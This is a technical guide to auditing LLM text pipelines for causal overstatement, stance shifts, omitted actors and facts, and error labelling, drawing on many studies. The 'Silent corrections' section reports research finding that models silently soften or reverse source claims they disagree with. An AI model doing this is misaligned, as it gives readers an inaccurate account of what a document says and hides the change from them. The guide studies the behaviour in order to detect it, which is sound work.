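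To avoid adding causal claims, a paraphrase stage should keep the source's wording for how two things are related. It should not change "was associated with" to "led to", "drove" or "reduced". The model does not need to add its own warning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) defines "causal caution" as declining to infer a cause from a correlation, naming what prevents the inference, such as a confounding factor, and proposing further tests. That is useful in an answer to a research question, but in a paraphrase it would add material that the source does not contain.

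### Changes of stance

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied how models affect the position a piece of writing takes. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to work without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. About half of the 55 ignored it or used it lightly, for instance to look up information. The rest had it write much of the text.

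The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the group without a model. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other writers. Essays by light users resembled those written without a model.

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, which weakens the comparison. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write for them, and they would probably have written more neutral essays even without it.

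A second experiment avoids that problem and is closer to what a pipeline does. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars, collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay came with an expert's feedback and the writer's own revision. The researchers gave the original drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with instructions ranging from general revision to grammar corrections only. They converted each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured its distance from the draft's embedding.

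The writers' own revisions moved the essays a short way in many different directions. The models moved them further and mostly in the same direction, towards a region that contained none of the human essays, even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. In one draft, the writer argued that the "perks" of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. In its grammar edit, Claude wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the writer's reason, so the conclusion no longer followed. Claude also deleted "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

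Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed conclusions in this way, but they give no rate for the grammar-only condition. The embeddings can't be used to calculate one, because they reflect style as well as meaning. The prompts were also somewhat contradictory, since the expert feedback could include requests for better evidence or reasoning while the instruction allowed only grammar corrections. But the feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also ran the edits without it, which made the models' essays more alike.

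Even minimal edits cut the number of pronouns by 31 to 56%. In an event report, losing "we believe" or "they said" can make someone's opinion read as fact. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) describes a similar shift in rewritten personal stories, from recounting events as they happened to more abstract reflection. A pipeline that rewrites witness statements before extracting events could lose some events this way.

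### Silent corrections of the source

So far the models have mostly made claims stronger, but they may weaken or reverse a claim that seems false or harmful. For example, if a leaflet says that a herbal tea cures diabetes, a model could report that the leaflet says the tea "may help", or even that the leaflet says the tea does not cure diabetes. In either case, the reader would not know that the claim had changed.

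Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair were the same except for the central claim, which was accepted in one and contrary to the model's likely beliefs in the other. Both presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The main measure is the difference in how often the model reported the two versions faithfully:

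> FaithGap = faithful reports of claims the model accepts − faithful reports of claims it rejects

When asked for a summary, all 22 model versions had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 percentage points for an early version of Tulu 3 8B to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models generally had wider gaps than smaller ones in the same family. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion. Asking the larger model to reason step by step widened its gap to 40.7. The gap was close to zero on disputed political and moral questions, where models had no firm belief.

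The size of the gap does not show how a model failed. On safety-related topics, a version of Tulu 3 70B silently reversed 46.9% of the claims it should have rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed only 1.3% of them and refused to summarise 46.6%. The study counts refusals as unfaithful even though they are visible, so Claude's score makes it look more deceptive than it was.

The problem grew during the later stages of training, especially in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Tulu 3 70B, this stage raised the gap from 4.2 to 31.2 points. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the effect to alignment training, which teaches models to be safe and helpful, but their experiment only partly supports this. When they removed the safety examples and retrained an 8-billion-parameter model, faithfulness on safety topics improved by 7.5 points,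 but the overall gap narrowed only from 21.8 to 20.2. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from models relying on knowledge from training rather than on the document.

Models made milder changes to real documents. Across 328 social media posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37 to 46% of the time when asked directly. The unfaithful summaries mostly softened the claims and hardly ever reversed them. The researchers suggest that informal posts assert things less forcefully than the invented studies did.

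There is a reasonable case for intervening. Someone may read the output without seeing the source, and a false medical claim could persuade them if a pipeline repeats it in clean, confident prose. If a person asks whether to drink the tea, the model should correct the claim that the tea cures diabetes. Zahraei and colleagues accept this for questions about what to do.

The case against correction is stronger when the task is to report what a document says. If the pipeline reversed the leaflet's claim, a health agency that tracks misinformation would record the leaflet as accurate. The model might also be mistaken, particularly about events more recent than its training data, and a silent correction gives the reader no chance to notice. Reporting the claim as written and putting any objection in a separate, labelled note addresses both concerns, and the study counts this as faithful. The reporting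 verb also matters, because "the leaflet claims" hints at doubt while "the leaflet says" is neutral.

These results are compatible with the finding that models usually make claims more certain. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's agreement with a scientific finding and how it changed the certainty, but their sentences came from ordinary research, which a model would seldom firmly reject. A pipeline could therefore overstate tentative findings and soften false claims in the same batch of documents, and averaging the changes in certainty would hide both errors.

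### Instructions and settings

Instructions help most when they specify what to preserve. The table lists the effects measured in these studies. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely next word.

| Instruction or setting | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the meaning and degree of certainty, and do not hallucinate | Changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% of paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% of news rewrites | Belem and colleagues |
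| Keep hedged statements hedged and add no new diagnoses | Findings that kept their level rose by 12 to 19 points in summaries and 7 to 10 in rewrites for patients | Du and colleagues |
| Do not introduce any inaccuracies | Odds of a broad conclusion rose by 90% | Peters and Chin-Yee |
| Report the source faithfully, without adding knowledge or opinion | Faithful reports of rejected claims rose by a median of 8.8 points, but fell for five of 15 models | Zahraei and colleagues |
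| Temperature 0 instead of 0.7 | Odds of a broad conclusion fell by 76% | Peters and Chin-Yee |
| Greedy decoding instead of temperature 1 | Changed certainty rose by 9 to 20% | Belem and colleagues |

The instruction to preserve certainty mainly reduced increases in certainty. The share of paraphrases that became more certain fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share that became less certain fell only from about 24% to 21%. Because the two errors were then roughly balanced, a builder who looked only at the average change in certainty could wrongly conclude that the instruction had solved the problem, even though about 40% of paraphrases still changed in certainty.

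General demands for accuracy are less dependable. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test this. Forbidding opinions can also make a model less faithful. Gemma 3 12B had often reported a false claim faithfully and added a separate disclaimer. When Zahraei and colleagues forbade such additions, its faithfulness on one group of safety topics fell by 26.3 points. It would be better to allow a disclaimer and tell the model where to put it.

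The two studies found opposite effects of temperature, and they differ in too many ways to say why. One measured the scope of summaries by older models, and the other the certainty of single sentences rewritten by newer ones. Temperature 0 makes output more repeatable, which helps an auditor, but a builder can't assume it also makes output more faithful.

Retraining had a larger effect on silent corrections. When Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs to favor the faithful summary and retrained their model on them, its FaithGap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Most builders can't retrain the model they use, but they can limit what it rewords. The pipeline can store "may have contributed to", "twelve of the 40 cranes" and "opposed" as fixed phrases and require the output to contain them. Code can then detect a missing phrase, but not a phrase attached to the wrong claim. For the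 most sensitive statements, the pipeline can skip the paraphrase and print the source sentence.

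## Missing actors and facts

A missing actor, like the missing "Monday" in the faulty output, is an error only if the task required it. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of instructions for patients leaving hospital, counts a missing detail as an omission only if it is clinically important and the patient's care depends on it. A news pipeline needs a similar rule based on its own task. If the task is to report who did what and who made each claim, the output must name the port authority, Ostrow Freight and the regulator. If the task is only to explain the shipping delay, the union may be the only actor it must name. Without such a rule, two annotators can agree on what the source and output contain but disagree on whether an omission is an error.

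### How an actor disappears

The simplest way to lose an actor is to drop the sentence that names it. Only one sentence of the pier passage mentions the regulator, so a summary that omits that sentence also omits the regulator.

A passive verb can drop the agent but keep the event. "The port authority closed Pier 4 on Monday" becomes "Pier 4 was closed on Monday", which is still a complete sentence and true to the source.

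An actor can also disappear when a noun replaces the verb. The faulty output begins "The closure of Pier 4 led to", and "closure" doesn't need a subject. Causal sentences encourage this because phrases such as "led to" usually join two nouns. If the linking stage labels an event "pier closure", the port authority is already missing when the paraphrase stage begins.

When a summary doesn't state who did something, readers may assume it was whichever actor is mentioned nearby. If a summary says that Pier 4 was closed and then quotes the regulator, some readers will assume that the regulator closed it. A missing agent is an omission only if the source gives one. The passage gives a reason for "Shipments were delayed" but no agent, so a summary with the same wording has lost nothing.

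Losing actors is more serious if it affects some kinds of actor more than others. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists naming or blurring whoever caused a harm among slanted writing techniques. In the paper's example, GPT-5.5 attributed harms to Christianity and its authorities, but attributed comparable harms in Islam to extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations. The model was writing its own arguments rather than rewriting a source, so this isn't evidence that pipelines lose actors selectively, but it is a reason to check whether the missing actors are mostly, say, companies or one side of a conflict.

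### How often clinical summaries leave things out

Medicine is a useful place to look for omission rates because clinicians have compared many AI-written notes with their sources. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of mock consultations. They report that 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated and 3.45% were omitted, so omissions look a little over twice as common.

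The two percentages have different denominators. The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences among the 12,999 sentences in the notes, and 1,712 omitted sentences among the 49,590 in the transcripts. Omissions outnumbered hallucinations by nine to one, or about 3.8 per note against 0.4. Of the errors that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, 286 were omissions and 84 were hallucinations. The 3.45% omission rate understates the share of relevant information lost, because a transcript contains greetings and small talk that no note should include.

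These totals combine 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, some of which did badly. In one, the model extracted facts from the transcript before writing the note. Major omissions rose from 24 in an earlier experiment without that step to 47, and major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25. The prompts also differed, so the extra step may not be the whole cause, but adding a stage doesn't guarantee a more complete note. A prompt that listed what the note had to keep, including important negative findings, drug allergies and quantities, worked better. The template changed too, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. The 2024 preprint, *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*, lists Tortus AI as an affiliation for every author, so the team was evaluating a kind of system its own company develops.

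Other studies count errors differently. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted the summaries that contained at least one error. An evaluation by Kahl and colleagues, cited in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), gives the total number of errors that clinicians flagged.

| Study | What was counted | Omissions | Hallucinations |
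|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | Summaries with at least one error | 47% | 42% |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Summaries with at least one error | 50% | 64% |
| Kahl and colleagues | Errors in 147 chart summaries | 46 | 5 |

The emergency summaries often left out physical findings, scan results and consultations with specialists. Leaving out a consultation also leaves out an actor, because the reader can't tell that another doctor saw the patient. Most of the errors were unlikely to cause harm, but the reviewer judged that two omissions could have caused permanent harm. In one of these, the summary left out the fact that staff had activated the hospital's stroke procedure. Both GPT models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date.

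### Why checking each statement misses omissions

Many checkers test whether the source supports each statement in the output. "Pier 4 was closed on Monday" passes this test even though it omits the port authority. An empty summary would also have no errors, as it would under the FRANK error types. To find omissions, a checker has to take each required fact in the source and look for it in the output.

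An obvious shortcut for finding omissions is to give a model both texts and ask whether anything is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version, and asked for the missing lines. They scored the answers using F1, expressed as a percentage.

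| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

Three of the models also had to find lines that the researchers had added. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code, and their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find missing lines. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem or code. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single missing actor would be hard to detect.

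Fu and colleagues suggest the cause is that a model's attention heads find each piece of text by a "key" computed from it, and a missing line has no key. When they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, performance rose by 35.7% on average. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the placeholders also showed where to look and how many lines to find. In practice, adding placeholders requires already knowing where the gaps are.

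These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score much higher. File-comparison software can find deleted lines without a language model if the rest of the text is unchanged, but it can't find omissions in a paraphrase, where nearly every line has changed.

### LLM judges and clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied paraphrased text in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. An AI scribe drafts a doctor's note from a recorded consultation, and an LLM judge compares the note with the transcript. The researchers did the study at Composo and disclose that they build evaluation tools commercially. They designed one of the two methods they recommend, though they have released the test pairs, prompts and judgments.

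Fox and colleagues first needed notes with known omissions. Two public collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, which other researchers commonly use as the correct answers. Fox and colleagues had a model audit 98 of these notes against their transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common type. Some notes also omitted a hedge. In one, a doctor's "I think" about a bruise became a definite diagnosis.

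The 100% figure comes from one model applying a strict standard, and the notes in one collection are brief by design, so they can properly omit much of what a patient says. Even so, with this many differences, a human-written summary can't be relied on to list what its source contains.

The researchers therefore built their own list of facts for each consultation. A model extracted the facts from the transcript without seeing any note, and had to support each one with a quotation. Other model calls checked the list. For 27 consultations that already had lists written by people, this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts. The researchers then corrected each clinician's note to match its list and made flawed copies with one change each. The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a corrected note and a flawed copy. The flawed copy lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has something added or altered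 in 202.

Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the checks. The set therefore also includes partial removals, where a fragment of the fact or a full restatement of it remains elsewhere in the note.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often the judge scores the flawed copy below the corrected note, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, all using a GPT-family model with no reasoning. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar gap in two of the designs, scoring about 0.95 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

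A working pipeline has only one version of each note, so the judge has no corrected copy to compare it with when deciding whether to flag it. The table shows how often each judge flagged notes with an omission and how often it wrongly flagged complete notes.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10, averaged over eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% |
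| Yes or no, eight answers combined | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Composo's own judge, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| Automatically optimised prompt, no reasoning | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| The same optimised prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Fact-list pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |

The researchers call a detector usable if it flags no more than 10% of complete notes and flags notes with an omission more often than complete ones, by a margin too large to be chance. They tried five kinds of remedy, and none produced a usable detector. They asked the judge about completeness as well as accuracy, changed the form of the answer, took more votes, reworded the instructions and had a program rewrite the prompt. Most of these changes made the judge flag more notes of both kinds, or fewer of both. The most useful change in wording was telling Composo's judge to report omissions, which raised detection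 from 13.1% to 25.6% without adding false alarms. Just deleting its instruction that omissions are not errors didn't help. The program's prompts seemed to improve results on the consultations used to choose them, but the gains disappeared on 47 others.

### What made omissions easier to find

The two methods that helped both replace one open question with many small ones. In the fact-list pipeline, a model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance, and a third checks whether each fact is in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It correctly flagged 72 of the 293 notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 3 of the 112 complete ones. It also identifies the missing fact whenever it flags a note.

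The other method, the automatically optimised prompt from the table, has the judge list the transcript's facts and look for each one in the note. The search that optimised the prompt tested it with the judge's reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, the judge caught more omissions than the pipeline for about a tenth of the price ($0.046 per note against $0.45). However, it returns only a score, so someone still has to find out what is missing.

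On a smaller set of pairs, adding the list of facts to an ordinary judge's prompt raised the judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634, but a simpler version of the pipeline, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. Adding reasoning to an ordinary prompt raised the score to 0.670, about the same as the optimised prompt's 0.669, so the optimised prompt's success may be due as much to reasoning as to its instructions. The researchers didn't test whether an ordinary prompt with reasoning would also give a usable rule for flagging notes.

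The pipeline has an advantage on this test because the researchers made the test in much the same way, by having a model list facts from the transcript. Their best reply is that a cruder fact-checking method with different prompts scored 0.801 on the same pairs. They report that a physician sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, but the physician is one of the paper's authors. No independent clinician has confirmed that the removed facts would count as omissions in practice.

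Neither method can show that a note is complete. In 57 of the omissions, a restatement of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of these and the optimised prompt caught four. They are often the least harmful omissions, since a careful reader may still find the fact, but the restatement was usually under a different heading from the one where the fact belonged.

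The thresholds also failed on 261 real notes from commercial scribes, where the pipeline's false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4% and the optimised prompt's from 6.2% to 44.2%. Some of these alarms may be real omissions that the earlier audit missed. After the researchers reset its threshold, the optimised prompt caught 32.2% of notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. They did not reset the pipeline's rule, so its performance on real notes is still unclear. Anyone who adopts either method will have to set the threshold using their own documents.

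### Checking a list of required facts

The same procedure works for an event pipeline. Evaluators list the facts that the task requires, grade their importance, and look for each one in the output. Whoever makes the list should work from the source alone, because someone who has read the output may unconsciously list only what it contains. The list shouldn't come from the pipeline's own event records either, because it would then omit any event that the extraction stage missed.

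Each entry should contain one fact and a supporting quotation. Separating the actor from the event is especially important, because if the entry is "The port authority closed Pier 4", a lenient checker may accept "Pier 4 was closed" even though it omits the actor. The table checks the faulty output against a list for the pier passage.

| Required fact | Importance | In the faulty output? |
|---|---|---|
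| Pier 4 closed | Critical | Yes |
| The port authority closed it | Critical | No |
| The collapse injured three dockworkers | Critical | Yes |
| Ostrow Freight operated the crane | Critical | No |
| The remark about corrosion came from the regulator | Critical | No |
| The union's refusal delayed shipments | Critical | No, the link is reversed |
| The closure was on Monday | Minor | No |

The grades depend on the reader. An insurer needs to know who operated the crane, while a customer waiting for a delivery may not. Written rules make grading more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details without written rules, Cohen's kappa was 0.18, barely above chance. With rules it was 0.66, though that test used a different pair of models and more items. Under their rules, the grader considers whether the next reader would act differently if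 the note were wrong, then whether the error removes a safeguard, and chooses the lower grade when in doubt.

The results should not be averaged, because an average can hide a missing critical fact. Another summary that included everything in the table except Ostrow Freight would have six of the seven facts, or 86%, and would pass an 80% threshold without naming the crane's operator. Fox and colleagues' lists had about 38 facts each, so one omission hardly changed the average. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of notes with an omission, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6%.

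The "critical" grade also has to be reserved for the most important facts. When the researchers extended the rule to facts of middling importance, detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. The pipeline still needs to check the statements that are present, because a list of required facts can't be used to detect invented ones.

### Two other detectors

Two other papers from 2026 change different parts of this procedure. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and colleagues replace the written rules for importance with a model trained on doctors' past decisions about what to include in a summary. They used GPT-5-mini to label which sentences in the patient records from 5,000 hospital admissions appeared in the doctor's summary, then trained a small model to predict this for new patients. *OmitEHR* ranks the sentences in a record by this prediction and uses a language model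 to identify which of the top 100 the AI-written summary does not cover.

The researchers tried it on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared it with a version in which GPT-5-mini judged importance instead. Two doctors reviewed each system's top ten suspected omissions per summary, without knowing which system had found them.

| Suspected omissions | *OmitEHR* | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
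|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one doctor | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Confirmed by both doctors | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |

*OmitEHR* also costs only $0.03 to $0.13 per summary because the language model doesn't read the whole record. However, the doctors reviewed only what the systems had flagged, so the study measures precision but not recall. On average, the top 100 sentences included only about half of the sentences labeled as worth including, and *OmitEHR* never checks the rest. Records repeat facts, so it may miss a smaller share of facts than of sentences. The doctors also saw a short model-written explanation with each suspected omission, which may have made them more willing to agree.

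A larger problem is that past summaries may be a poor guide to what matters. If doctors at the hospital routinely leave something out, *OmitEHR* will learn to leave it out too, and the audit by Fox and colleagues suggests that clinicians' notes leave out a lot. The method also needs thousands of documents with human summaries, which a newspaper archive might have but a pipeline for a new subject won't.

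The other paper changes the final check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, alter a fact in the source and measure how much less likely a language model then finds the same summary:

> Dependence on the fact = log-likelihood of the summary given the original source − log-likelihood given the altered source

The log-likelihood is an average over the words or word pieces in the summary. For the pier passage, an auditor could change "three dockworkers" to "five dockworkers". This should make a summary with "three" less likely but hardly change the likelihood of one with "several". Low dependence on a detail therefore suggests that the summary omits it.

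The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without, using four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They report AUROC, the probability that a summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than one without, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging over up to three alterations per fact gave an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825, while the best method that only compared the texts reached 0.640.

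Much of the signal may come from wording rather than meaning. With one alteration per fact, AUROC fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624 after the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the result. Deleting the fact from the source worked about as well as altering it, so an auditor might not need to invent alternatives.

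*COVERAGE-TRACE* requires a list of the facts to check for and a model that reveals the probability of each word in a given text. The test facts were mostly reasons, qualifications and quantities, with no category for actors. Many of the "omissions" replaced a detail with something vaguer, such as "several years" for "two years". It is therefore unknown how well the method would detect a missing actor, such as a port authority.

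### Counting the actors

An auditor who mainly cares about actors can start with a simple count:

> Actor recall = required actors that appear in the output ÷ required actors in the source

The pier passage has five actors: the port authority, Ostrow Freight, the three dockworkers, the regulator and the union. The faulty output keeps the dockworkers and the union, so its actor recall is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

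Software can automate part of this. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a similar measure for a stage that splits sentences into claims. Its Entity Preservation Rate is the share of names, places, dates and numbers in the source sentence that appear in at least one claim. The rate was 94% to 100% on two test sets and as low as 82% on a set of news sentences, with models ranging from Phi-3-mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tran and colleagues warn that some of the apparent losses may be harmless rewordings, because the software matches the text of a name and misses other ways of referring to the same thing.

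In the pier passage, an exact search for "the dockworkers' union" would miss "the union" and lower the faulty output's recall to 20%. Software that looks only for proper names would probably recognise Ostrow Freight but not "the port authority" or "the regulator", so a summary that kept only the company could score 100%. A list of acceptable wordings for each actor, written by someone who has read the source, avoids both errors.

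An output can also include a name but be wrong or unclear about who did what. "Ostrow Freight closed Pier 4" includes the company but gives it the wrong role. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a sentence about Albert Einstein becomes two claims, and the second begins "He received the Nobel Prize". The preservation rate is 100% because the first claim names Einstein, but anyone who stores or checks the second claim separately won't know who "he" is.

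Counting actors event by event is safer. For each required event, a person or a model reads only the output and answers a question such as "Who closed Pier 4?", or answers "not stated". The auditor then compares the answer with the source. If the port authority closed the pier in the source, but the output has only "Pier 4 was closed" or "the closure of Pier 4", the answer is "not stated". The test therefore catches passives and nouns that a search for names can miss.

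## Labelling a sample and estimating the error rate

One scored passage says little about a pipeline that processes thousands of documents. Estimating an error rate takes a reference set, which is a sample of documents that people have labelled by hand. The work has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of documents.
2. Write the labelling rules and try them out.
3. Have two people label the sample independently.
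4. Settle their disagreements.
5. Compute a rate for each stage, with its uncertainty.

Summaries that people have already written are a poor substitute, since the clinicians' notes that Fox and colleagues audited all differed from their transcripts.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor should pick documents at random from those the pipeline actually processes, and save the output of every stage. Choosing documents that look difficult is a good way to find errors, but the resulting error rate applies only to difficult documents. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose passages where automatic detectors disagreed about most of the summaries, so that experts would not waste time on obvious errors. They found a clear and unwelcome error in 39% of GPT-4o's summaries, and warn that such figures may not hold for ordinary summaries.

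An auditor can over-sample a rare kind of document if they correct for it when estimating the error rate. Suppose long reports produce 10% of a pipeline's claims but make up half of the labelled ones, and the error rate is 10% in long reports and 2% in short ones. The error rate in the labelled sample is 6%, but the pipeline's actual rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

An auditor should test the labelling rules on a few documents and leave those documents out of the final count. In a pilot on 30 summaries, Bao and colleagues found that their annotators didn't know the vocabulary of European sports and that some passages contradicted themselves. They dropped the affected passages, which is reasonable for a benchmark. But a pipeline will keep receiving such documents, so its auditor needs a labeller who knows the subject and a rule for sources that contradict themselves.

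### Rules for borderline claims

Most claims are easy to label. The trouble comes from claims that are probably true, that nobody would object to, and that the source doesn't quite support. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, wrote a decision tree for these cases. The annotator asks:

1. Does the sentence state any fact? If not, the label is No-Fact.
2. Does the document entail it? If so, it is Explicitly-Supported when every event, relation and state in it has an equivalent in the document, and Implicitly-Supported otherwise.
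3. Does it contradict the document? If so, it is Contradicting.
4. Do the document and outside knowledge together entail it? If so, it is Out-Dependent. If not, it is Fabricated.

A sentence is Ambiguous if different readings of it lead to different labels. These examples apply the scheme to the pier passage:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | The port authority shut Pier 4 on Monday. |
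| Implicitly-Supported | The crane collapsed on Wednesday. |
| Contradicting | Nobody was hurt in the collapse. |
| Out-Dependent | Corrosion, which salt water speeds up, may have contributed to the collapse. |
| Fabricated | The closure of Pier 4 led to the collapse. |
| Ambiguous | Three dockworkers were hurt, and the dockworkers refused to work near the site. |

In the last example, "the dockworkers" could mean the union's members, which the passage supports, or the three who were injured, which it doesn't.

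In one real Out-Dependent case, an article said the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model wrote that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call that a paraphrase, but someone who doesn't know that the winner receives a green jacket would find no support for it in the article.

Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They put 74% in the two supported classes, 15% in the two unfaithful classes, 9% in Out-Dependent and under 1% in Ambiguous. The last two classes are borderline, and they matter most for the better models. Only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, but another 16% were borderline, so its error rate could be 6% or 22% depending on whether borderline sentences count as errors. Many published studies never state whether they count them.

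Bao and colleagues handle the same problem with different labels. A "benign" hallucination is clearly absent from the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. A "questionable" hallucination is one people may disagree about. Everything else that the source doesn't support is "unwanted". The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one error, under successively wider definitions of an error.

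| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 52.5 | 65.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3 | 54.1 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2 | 62.3 | 83.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.9 | 78.7 | 85.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of the ten models under the narrow definition but ties for seventh under the wide one because it added a lot of background that readers might like.

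Ding and colleagues object that "benign" and "questionable" are too subjective to apply consistently. One summary dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014 when the article said only that it was the prize's 46th year. All the original annotators accepted this as consistent with the source, although checking it requires looking up when the prize began. The objection is fair. For an event pipeline, the decision tree is the better starting point because an annotator can't observe whether a reader would welcome an addition. The tree is slower to use, though, because annotators had to search the web and cite a reliable page for every Out-Dependent sentence, and they would label a true statement Fabricated if they failed to confirm it.

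The search is unnecessary if a pipeline must report only what its documents contain. Out-Dependent and Fabricated claims are both unfaithful under that requirement, so a single label, "not in the source", covers them. Separating them is worth the effort if the builder wants to know how many of the additions are also false.

Neither scheme settles some questions that an event pipeline raises, so the auditor has to write further rules:

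- **Implied links.** The rules must say whether the link from the collapse to the union's refusal belongs in the reference set.
- **Certainty.** A link can have the right events and direction but lack its "may". Certainty needs its own column, separate from whether the link exists.
- **Attribution.** Ding and colleagues treat a quotation with a clear source as reliable, so a summary may state its content as fact. If the regulator counts as a clear source, a summary of the pier passage could drop "the regulator said" without penalty. That rule is wrong for a pipeline that has to report who made each claim.

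Each rule should come with one example that meets it and one that doesn't. Each label should apply to a single claim. The first sentence of the faulty output contains a fabricated link, a lost hedge and a correct report of the injuries, so one label for the whole sentence would hide at least one of them.

### Labelling twice

When two people label the same claims independently, how often they agree shows how clear the rules are. Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose each labeller marks 12 of 300 claims as errors, but only six of those claims are marked by both. They disagree on 12 claims and agree on 288, or 96%. Two people who each marked 4% of the claims at random would agree 92.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only (0.960 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48.

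The estimated error rate in the example also depends on how disputes are settled. Each labeller alone would report 4%. Counting only the errors both marked gives 2%, and counting those either marked gives 6%.

Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha. It was 0.748 on whether a summary was consistent or unwanted when they left out the borderline labels. It fell to 0.679 when they counted benign cases as consistent, and to 0.58 when they made "questionable" a third option. The annotators were specialists, and about half had published on hallucination, but their agreement in the first round of labelling was sometimes as low as zero. It rose only after a second round in which they discussed their differences. The published figures seem to come after that discussion, so they partly reflect annotators persuading one another. An auditor should keep the first-round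 labels and report agreement on those.

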